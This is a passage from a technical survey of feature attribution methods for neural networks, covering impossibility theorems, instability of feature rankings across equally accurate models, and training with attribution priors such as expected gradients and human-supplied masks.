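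SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input (gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simple enough for a gradient to remain accurate over a larger range.

The image results deserve less weight than the tabular ones. Each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does. Integrated gradients also used only 20 points along the line, the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues found adequate. But on the tabular tasks, which are close to what a loan applicant would want to know, the methods with the better axioms did worse than the plain gradient.

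### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more, and the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature. They show that n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

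$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000 trials for better than 90%. The formula also requires a known limit L on the model's steepness, and L may be too big for the formula to be practical for a large network. Still, this approach needs no reference explanation, and its answer is faithful by construction because it comes from the model's own outputs.

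In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) apply the same advice to the internal parts of language models. Their method learns to rank the parts' importance by directly minimising a loss the user chooses, such as the damage to the model's answer when only the top-ranked parts work normally. They point out that the theorem doesn't cover their method because it is neither complete nor linear.

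### What the theorem leaves open

Integrated gradients, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline, still satisfy the dummy axiom, so a feature with a nonzero attribution must affect the model's output somewhere. The converse is false because a feature can affect the output and still receive zero attribution, as in |x − ½|. An auditor can therefore treat a large attribution on a watermark as evidence that the model uses it, but cannot treat a zero attribution as evidence that the model doesn't.

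The theorem also does not apply to models too simple to meet the second assumption. For instance, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how simple a model of tabular data must be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs further than the explained prediction alone does.

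For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the function may also have tiny ripples, the gradient at that point could be almost anything, so it is uninformative as an explanation. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't fix this, and Bilodeau's theorem still applies to complete and linear methods under that limit. Gradients become informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

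Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is similarly informative for decision trees of limited depth but uninformative when depth is unlimited. SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match these outputs and still make any predictions on a finite sample of points that share none. This holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

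The positive results are weaker than they may seem, because an explanation counts as informative if it has any chance, however small, of ruling something out. But they suggest that how well a model can be explained depends as much on the model as on the explanation method, which is one argument for training models with explanation in mind.

### Gradient times input

Completeness, dummy and linearity also restrict the attributions themselves more than one might expect. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that these three axioms push every method towards a much simpler one, gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's slope by its value. (They call dummy "sensitivity".)

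The argument approximates the model f by a linear function around some point x₀ and calls the error R. By linearity, one can attribute the pieces separately. The constant piece depends on no feature, so dummy gives everyone zero. Each linear piece depends on one feature, so dummy gives the other features zero and completeness gives that feature the whole change. This leaves

$$\phi_i(x, f) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0) + \phi_i(x, R),$$

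where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is zero and x₀ is the input itself, the first term is gradient times input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau then show that, for d features with values between 0 and 1, the size of the second term is at most LdM/2. M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. Integrated gradients has no such L, because a ripple that barely changes the output can have very steep slopes. Its remainder is still bounded, because limited curvature keeps the slopes along the line close to the slope at x₀.

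The curvature determines how close this brings a method to gradient times input. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓, so the remainders are −4/3 and −⅔, two thirds the size of the main terms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners. But the curvature at a smoothed corner grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, so the bound guarantees little for the networks people use. The result is best read as a warning that, for nearly linear models, elaborate methods that satisfy the axioms add little to gradient times input.

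Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They decide what the attributions should be for the simplest possible models and build up from there, instead of stating further axioms. Their simplest model outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside. With two features, suppose the box covers a to b on the first and c to d on the second. The first feature gets d − c if its value lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. The second gets b − a if its value lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise. They reason that if the box covers nearly the whole range of the second feature, being inside it depends mostly on the first.

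Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of small boxes. Adding up the attributions of the boxes, and letting them shrink, gives

$$\phi(x, f) = \left(\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,\ \int_0^1 f(z, x_2)\,dz\right).$$

Each feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other ranges from 0 to 1. This is called partial dependence. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions are ½ for x₁ and ⅓ for x₂.

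The old axioms no longer hold. Those two numbers don't add up to the output of 1. Worse, for the model f = x₁ at (1, 1), the unused feature x₂ gets an attribution of ½. Subtracting the model's average output from every attribution fixes this. The framework allows that subtraction because any weighting of the possible inputs defines a method, but someone then has to choose the weighting.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a step towards choosing it by measuring how many of the important features a method finds. But they know which features are important only for linear models, so reference explanations are still needed. Giving up completeness doesn't restore information about local behaviour either. With a single feature, their formula returns the model's output, which at x = 1 is ½ for both |x − ½| and 1 − |x − ½|, although the first is rising there and the second is falling.

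### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Training the same network again from a different random seed usually produces a different model with about the same accuracy, and its attributions may differ too. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used four methods, including integrated gradients, to compare attributions between models that assigned the same class to the same input. These models often relied on different features. On tabular data, varying the initial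 weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features. It also often produced the fewest models close to the best accuracy, so the number of good models does not reliably indicate how much their explanations differ.

Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes people who are classified identically by a tree-based model and a linear model but would have to change different things under each to get a different decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models.

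### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
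- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which concerns sums.

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements, and the two figures nearly always agree. One training run may put all the weight on the payslips and another may put it on the bank statements, with almost identical predictions. A complete ranking must put one of the two figures first, say the payslips. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the payslips first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that uses the bank statements. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

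The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features differently, and correlation between features makes such models likely. The result is less damaging to attribution methods than "impossibility" suggests, because the two models in the example use different figures, and a faithful explanation should change when one model replaces the other. The theorem is a problem for people who want to learn from one model which features matter in the world, or who expect a lender's stated reasons to stay the same after a routine update.

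To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, to train 20 models on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which was more important. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

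A single unstable pair is enough for a data set to count as unstable, so part of that difference arises because larger data sets contain more pairs. Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a lower bound, since instability can go undetected with only 20 models. But with so few models, a fairly stable pair can also cross the 10% line by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a data set with hundreds of pairs. When they repeated the analysis on eight data sets with three different settings, between 50% and 75% of the data sets were unstable.

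Correlation makes feature rankings unstable only when the features are also about equally important. In a breast cancer data set, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no instability.

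On the breast cancer data, 87% of all pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for trees. SHAP values for networks are estimates, so estimation noise could explain some of this instability. To test this, Caraker and colleagues computed the values 20 times for a single network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from real differences between the networks.

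The consequences could be serious for the rejected loan applicants whom American law entitles to an explanation. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values. If two features are interchangeable, each dominates in about half of the models, so their averages converge. They report a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from noise. This gives up completeness for stability. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 18.7% to 3.7%.

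Features that differ only slightly in importance need many more models. For the two measures of nucleus size, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. That zero is probably an artefact, because only 50 models were available and every ensemble of 50 would have contained the same models. Caraker and colleagues' own formula gives about 120 models as the number needed to reduce this pair's rate to 5%.

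The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model in use. If the lender's model relies entirely on payslips, a tie between payslips and bank statements fairly summarizes what the data support but doesn't correctly explain why that model rejected someone. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about which rankings are unstable.

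## Attribution priors: smoothness, related features and sparsity as training penalties

Training can produce many networks that are about equally accurate but use different features. An attribution prior influences which of these networks training produces, whereas averaging their explanations, as Caraker and colleagues propose, leaves the networks unchanged.

Suppose a lender's model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an applicant's income according to payslips and x₂ is the nearly identical figure from bank statements. The data show only that the two weights should add up to, say, 1. Penalizing differences between the two attributions leads to weights of ½ and ½, while penalizing the spread of credit across features leads to a weight of 1 on one figure and 0 on the other. The two resulting models make nearly the same predictions but have different weights, so their correct explanations also differ.

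### The training objective

In the version of their work that Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels published in 2021 with Lundberg and Lee, training looks for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big).$$

θ is the network's weights, X the training inputs and y their labels. L is the usual loss, which measures prediction errors. Φ holds the attributions, one for each feature of each example, and Ω reduces them to a single number that is low when they have the stated property. λ sets how much that number counts relative to L.

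Ω can be any differentiable function, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the loss. The attributions already contain gradients of the output, so each step requires differentiating a gradient, which slows training.

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics. If the errors are Gaussian, the weights that minimise the squared error also make the labels most probable. Adding λΩ to the loss amounts to multiplying the labels' probability by e^(−λΩ), as if we had believed before seeing the data that networks with a low Ω were more likely to be right. With λ = 1, a network whose Ω is lower by 2 starts out about seven times as probable. In practice λ need not express such a belief. For images, Erion and colleagues tried many values and kept the one that lowered the penalty most without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount.

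Erion and colleagues penalise relations between attributions, so they don't need targets. When a penalty does use targets, they can come from a model instead of a person. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes taking them from the integrated gradients of a model trained first, but this can pass that model's biases on to the next one.

### Expected gradients

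A training penalty needs new attributions at every step because the weights keep changing. Integrated gradients is very slow for this purpose because it computes many gradients per example. Erion and colleagues cite a text classifier that took up to 30 times as long to train with such a penalty, even though the gradients passed through only part of the network.

Their alternative, expected gradients, starts from the same formula and makes two changes. It draws the baseline x′ at random from the training data D, which avoids having to choose one. It also replaces the integral over α by an average over random values of α. This does not change the result, because an integral from 0 to 1 is the average over a uniformly distributed α. The formula becomes

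$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each draw of x′ and α requires only one gradient. The average over all draws equals integrated gradients averaged over all training examples as baselines, so it still satisfies the axioms. Some researchers use the name "expected gradients" more loosely. Arora and colleagues, for instance, define it only by the random point on the line.

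For the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline fixed at 0, a single draw gives an attribution of 2 if α is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Both values are wrong, but their average is the correct attribution of 1.

Erion and colleagues nevertheless found that one draw per example is enough to train image classifiers. They argue that the errors in the attributions cancel in the same way as the errors in ordinary training, which estimates the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. Those errors largely cancel over thousands of steps. The baselines don't require loading more data, because each example can use another example from its batch.

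This argument isn't quite complete, because the penalties are not linear in the attributions. Take the function

$$f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0). The first feature raises the output during the first half of the line and the second feature during the second half, so each gets 1. A single draw gives either 2 and 0 or 0 and 2. A penalty on the absolute difference between the attributions should be 0, but on every draw it is 2, and averaging over steps cannot remove that. Training with single draws therefore favours features that have similar effects at each point of the line, which is stricter than requiring similar totals.

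Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, also point out that an attribution from a single draw satisfies only one of the usual axioms, the dummy axiom. Erion and colleagues used one draw per example for images, but ten for drug response and 100 for survival.

Erion and colleagues used synthetic data with two correlated features to measure how quickly a penalty removed the model's dependence on one of them. Expected gradients with a single draw did best, scoring 0.15 (lower is faster), compared with 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.99 for integrated gradients.

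Erion and colleagues also tested how well each method found the important features, by masking features and recording how the output changed. They report that expected gradients scored best on 17 of 18 measures for one synthetic data set. The margins over integrated gradients were small, for example 3.61 against 3.54. Many of the measures replace a feature with its average or with values from other examples, which favors expected gradients because its baselines also come from the data. The test is better evidence against plain gradients than against integrated gradients, since plain gradients scored little better than random attributions on many measures.

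### Three penalties

The smoothness penalty, for images, adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} \big|\phi^\ell_{i+1,j} - \phi^\ell_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi^\ell_{i,j+1} - \phi^\ell_{i,j}\big|,$$

where φ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j of image ℓ. The name for this quantity is total variation. For a single row of pixels with attributions (1, 0, 1, 0) it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) it is 0. Both rows add up to 2, so completeness allows either.

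Training could also lower this penalty without smoothing the attributions. Dividing all of a network's class scores by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes every attribution, and therefore the penalty, 100 times smaller. To prevent this, Erion and colleagues divide each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

The graph penalty applies the same idea to features that are related but have no position, such as genes. It needs a graph in which the link between genes i and j has a weight W, which is larger for genes that interact more strongly or more probably. Counting each link once, the penalty is

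$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{i,j}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2,$$

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i over all examples. Two genes with a link of weight 1 and average attributions of 3 and 1 incur a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4. If both have 2, the penalty is 0. Because the formula uses absolute values, a gene that raises the prediction and one that lowers it can still count as similar.

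The sparsity penalty uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unequal incomes are. For p features it is

$$G = \frac{1}{pS}\sum_{i<j} |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|,$$

where S is the total of the p average attributions and the sum counts each pair of features once. The penalty is −2G, so lowering it makes the attributions more unequal. For (4, 0, 0, 0), three of the six pairs differ by 4 and the rest by 0. That gives 12 / (4 × 4) = 0.75, the highest possible value for four features. Equal attributions give 0.

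A more common way to obtain sparse models is the L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. It prefers (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 2, to (4, 0, 0, 0), although the first uses every feature. The Gini coefficient depends only on how the credit is distributed. Here are four ways of dividing 4 points:

| Attributions | Total variation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.75 |
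| (2, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The smoothness penalty is lowest when all attributions are equal, which is also when the sparsity penalty is highest. Neither property can therefore be a general requirement on explanations, the way the dummy axiom is. Each reflects a belief about one kind of task, and anyone who uses the penalty needs a reason for that belief, even though they don't have to annotate examples.

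### Experiments with images

Erion and colleagues trained a small network with the smoothness penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits with added random noise. It handled noise better than an ordinary network but was less accurate on clean digits (98.4% versus 99.3%). In the published version, they report that applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave much less robustness. In the supplement to their preprint, however, they describe the two penalties as performing similarly on MNIST, so the reported difference deserves little weight.

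On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 93% to 85%. The same penalty on plain gradients did not produce this robustness to noise.

Those results come from a setting that allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to 10%. With a limit of 1%, clean accuracy was 92.5% and robustness improved modestly. Penalising plain gradients also gave a small gain under the 1% limit. The clear advantage of expected gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore comes with a loss of accuracy that many developers would not accept.

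The axioms probably don't explain that advantage, because integrated gradients satisfies the same axioms when computed accurately, yet penalising it gave less robustness. Erion and colleagues found that most of the difference came from picking random points on the line. A version with random points but a single fixed baseline was also very robust. One possible reason is that single draws impose a stricter condition.

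They also continued training an existing network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The smoothness penalty made the maps clearer but again reduced accuracy, from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data, and to 67.4% after another quarter of a pass with λ doubled.

### Drug response and survival

The graph penalty improved predictions. The task was to use the activity of a patient's genes to predict the concentration of a drug that would kill half of the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 145 drugs and 218 people with acute myeloid leukaemia, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data. Erion and colleagues first trained an ordinary network, then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between lowering the prediction error and lowering the graph penalty.

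Over ten retrainings, the penalty significantly improved predictions for new patients (p = 0.002), although even the best model left more than half of the variation in drug response unexplained. Several controls gave no significant improvement over an ordinary network:

- a graph with the same number of links in random places (p = 0.23)
- a penalty that pulled all attributions towards zero and ignored the graph (p = 0.12)
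- the extra passes through the data without any penalty (p = 0.76)
- the graph penalty on plain gradients

The random graph is the most important control. Using it in the same form of penalty did not improve performance, so the biological knowledge in the real graph probably explains the gain. The real graph also helped a linear model.

Erion and colleagues also report that the network's most important genes were significantly concentrated in more than 150 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the predictions for new patients because, as they acknowledge, a penalty that spreads credit among related genes will tend to fill the list with related genes.

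They tested the sparsity penalty on an American health survey of 13,000 people, predicting who would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on only 100 people, used another 100 to choose λ, and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random samples. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random person who died.

The sparsity penalty gave better predictions than every established alternative it was tested against, including L1 penalties on the network's weights (p < 0.0001). It also gave the sparsest models, but sparsity was measured by the Gini coefficient of the attributions, which the penalty directly raises.

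This experiment is the strongest evidence for using expected gradients rather than plain gradients. With the Gini penalty on plain gradients, models were sparser but predicted less well than with L1 penalties on the weights. With an L1 penalty on plain gradients, they did poorly on both sparsity and prediction. Models also predicted significantly less well with an L1 penalty on expected gradients than with the Gini penalty on expected gradients.

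### Networks without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues repeated the survival experiment with different numbers of draws and found that predictions improved as the number rose. Accurate attributions therefore help during training, but they take a lot of computation. Hesse and colleagues avoid this computation by changing the network so that integrated gradients can be calculated exactly from a single gradient.

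A layer of a ReLU network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies ReLU to the results. Hesse and colleagues leave out the biases. Multiplying the input by a number a ≥ 0 then multiplies every weighted sum by a. ReLU preserves this factor, because multiplying by a positive number does not change any sign, and a factor of 0 makes everything 0. The factor passes through every layer in this way, so the network F satisfies

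$$F(ax) = a\,F(x) \quad \text{for all } a \ge 0.$$

Let Fᵢ(x) be the slope of F in feature i at the point x. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives a·Fᵢ(ax) = a·Fᵢ(x), and dividing by a shows that Fᵢ(ax) = Fᵢ(x) for every a > 0. In other words, the slope is the same everywhere on the line from zero to x. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients therefore becomes

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 F_i(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,F_i(x),$$

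which is gradient times input. The proof needs F to have a gradient at x.

Gradient times input can satisfy completeness for a nonlinear model, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they write that it does so only for linear models. For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is nonlinear because it is flat wherever x₂ exceeds 2x₁. At (3, 1), its output is 5 and its slopes are 2 and −1, so the attributions are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to the output. On the line from zero to this input, the output at (3α, α) is 5α, so ReLU stays switched on and the slopes don't change.

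Hesse and colleagues prove a more general version. If F(ax) = aᵏF(x), integrated gradients is gradient times input divided by k. For x₁²x₂, multiplying both features by a multiplies the function by a³, so k is 3. This is why, at (1, 1), gradient times input gave 2 and 1 while integrated gradients gave ⅔ and ⅓.

The saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) needs its biases. Without them the output along any line from zero must itself be a straight line, so it cannot rise and then level off. Leaving out the biases solves the saturation problem by excluding the functions that cause it, which might be expected to hurt accuracy. On ImageNet the loss was small. These are the percentages of photographs for which the correct class was among the network's top five:

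| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| VGG16 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 91.1 |

In the survival experiment, leaving out the biases hardly affected an ordinary network. With the sparsity penalty, Hesse and colleagues' method predicted better than any other method that used one gradient per example. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match it and did slightly better with more.

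They also compared training times for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A step took 1.12 seconds using expected gradients with 32 draws and 0.0086 seconds using their method, which is about 130 times faster. This probably overstates the saving, because Erion and colleagues used 32 draws for survival data but only one for image classifiers. Still, anyone who needs accurate attributions during training will save a lot of time with the faster method.

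Another advantage of bias-free networks is that dividing a feature's attribution by its value gives the slope at the input, so we can tell from the attribution whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee this for networks in general.

The main drawback is that the baseline has to be zero. In standardised data, such as the survey data that Erion and colleagues standardised, zero represents the average person, so an average blood pressure gets no credit for anyone's predicted survival. The method also doesn't suit every architecture. Transformers, for instance, compute attention weights with an exponential function, so removing the biases isn't enough to give them the required property.

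### Later uses in genomics

Attribution priors suit genomics because biologists know much about what an explanation should look like, even when they don't know the explanation for a particular sequence. Proteins that control genes bind to motifs, short stretches of DNA about 6 to 20 letters long. In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) train networks to predict where these proteins bind. The attributions of ordinary networks often fluctuate too quickly from one letter to the next to reflect a motif.

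The penalty treats the attributions along a sequence as a wave, which a Fourier transform splits into slow and fast components. The penalty grows with the share of components that vary faster than a motif of six or seven letters would. The formula does not use the location or number of motifs in a sequence.

Tseng and colleagues compute the penalty from plain gradients to save time, but evaluate the networks with DeepSHAP, using shuffled DNA as the baseline. Evaluating with a different attribution method checks whether the penalty improves more than the gradients it acts on. With the penalty, networks started from different random seeds gave more similar attributions to the DNA letters on all the data sets, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

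They then compared the attributions with separate, more precise measurements of binding. For networks that predict a detailed binding profile for three stem-cell proteins, the share of importance inside the measured binding sites rose from 69% to 79%. This is good evidence that the attributions became more useful to biologists, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because binding sites are a property of cells, not of the network.

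Noisy attributions are still a problem in regulatory genomics. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, explain that training for accuracy alone can produce a function that is rough on a small scale, which makes gradients unstable even when predictions are good. Gradients also describe tiny changes to the input, whereas a DNA letter can only change into another letter. To address both problems, they recommend correcting the attributions after they are computed.

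Other recent work builds the prior into the network's structure. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) uses known links between regulatory genes and their targets to restrict which genes a transformer can combine. Without this restriction, the most important genes differed almost completely from run to run among networks with similar accuracy. Unlike the graph penalty for leukaemia, the restriction had little effect on accuracy and mainly changed how the network organised its use of genes. *AttnGen* (2026) has the network estimate the importance of each DNA letter as it makes a prediction, then masks the unimportant letters to check whether the prediction holds, which tests faithfulness more directly than the genomic comparisons with binding sites.

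### A changed model and a faithful map

Erion and colleagues object to smoothing attribution maps without changing the model, and SmoothGrad shows why. It averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, which, as Sarpong and Commey explain, in effect replaces the model with a blurred version. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 0 at x = 2, but SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 0.16, because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The value 0.16 is the slope of a different model, one that averages its output over noisy inputs.

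Training with a penalty changes the model. It changed the networks' accuracy on noisy photographs and on new patients, which is measured without using attributions. On ImageNet, the maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients also became clearer, although the penalty used neither method.

It does not follow that the new maps are faithful to the new model. A penalty acts on attributions, and training can lower it in any way that changes them. Consider two features that are nearly always equal, and the function

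$$f = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where clip leaves numbers between −0.02 and 0.02 unchanged and cuts all others off at those limits. This function never differs from x₁ by more than 0.01, so for practical purposes it ignores x₂. But wherever the features are equal, both slopes are ½. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and a penalty on their difference is 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by only 0.01, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 0.99.

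A ReLU network can represent this function, but training may not find it. Checking this requires changing the features of a trained network and observing its output, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Erion and colleagues' masking tests on synthetic data evaluate expected gradients as a method, so they do not show whether the maps of networks trained with the three penalties are faithful.

Accuracy alone would not reveal such a problem. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports training image networks with a related penalty at different strengths. For one network, the attributions' directional consistency rose from 49% without the penalty to 74% with a moderate one, then fell to 42% with a strong one. A vision transformer stayed accurate under a strong penalty, but its attributions lost all usable structure.

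A limit on how abruptly a model's slopes can change may be a better property to train for. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows why with a one-layer model H(w·x), where H is a smooth function and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Its gradient is H′(w·x) times w, which is stable if H has little curvature and the weights are small. The paper therefore recommends training methods that control a model's sensitivity and curvature. Limiting curvature is more directly connected to faithfulness than smoothness across pixels is, because Günther and colleagues found that gradients become informative once the slope can change only so fast. A strict enough limit would also rule out the clipped function above, whose slope in x₂ drops from ½ to 0 as soon as the two features differ by more than 0.02.

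## Priors taken from human hints, feature descriptions and language models

The penalties of Erion and colleagues express general beliefs, for example that neighbouring pixels matter about equally. People often know something more specific, such as that a hospital's watermark should not affect a diagnosis. A penalty built on such knowledge can rule out more bad models, but someone has to supply it, and any mistakes in it will influence training.

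### Masks over irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask people to mark the features that should not matter. Let A be 1 for a feature d that is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

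where ŷ is the probability the network gives to class k, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term measures prediction errors, the second penalises slopes at the marked features, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Ross and colleagues shrink the slopes of irrelevant features, rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how steep the relevant ones should be.

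They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Applying the penalty to the squares during training brought test accuracy back to about 96%, the score of the same network on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares, because it is based on accuracy when the shades are random, not on the gradients that the penalty shrinks.

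λ₁ is usually set by accuracy on held-out examples, but that fails here because the held-out images contain the same squares, so a model that uses the shortcut still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

Their formula also has a weakness when there are only two classes, because the network can lower the penalty by becoming less certain, without changing which features it uses. The slope inside the brackets then equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the difference between the two class scores, where p is the probability of the first class. At p = 0.6 the factor is −0.2, and squaring it reduces the penalty to 4% of what it would be without the factor. At p = ½ the penalty is zero.

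People don't have to mask every example. On a toy data set with two equally good rules, masking about 5% of the images made the network switch rules, and masking 50 images (0.2%) was enough if every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also tried training without human masks. They trained a network, masked the features with the largest gradients, and trained another. On the digits with squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy. An expert must still decide which network relies on better features, because the procedure would also steer a good network away from the right ones.

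### Descriptions of features

Masks don't suit data such as gene activity, because nobody can say which of 12,000 genes are irrelevant for a particular patient. But biologists do know general facts about each gene, such as whether it regulates others. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, train a second network to work out how these facts relate to importance. The joint objective is

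$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x,y}\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_x\sum_i \big|\phi_i(x) - g(m_i)\big|.$$

Here f is the prediction network, φ its attributions (computed with expected gradients), mᵢ the description of feature i, and g the network that predicts a feature's importance from its description. Training alternates between f and g. If regulator genes tend to receive large attributions, g learns to predict high importance for regulator genes, and the penalty then pushes f to rely more on other regulator genes.

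One task was to predict the level of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 tissue samples. Each gene had a description of four numbers. The other was to predict how the leukaemia cells of 217 patients would respond to a drug. These are the mean squared errors, with standard errors over five splits of the data:

| Model | Amyloid | Drug response |
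|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
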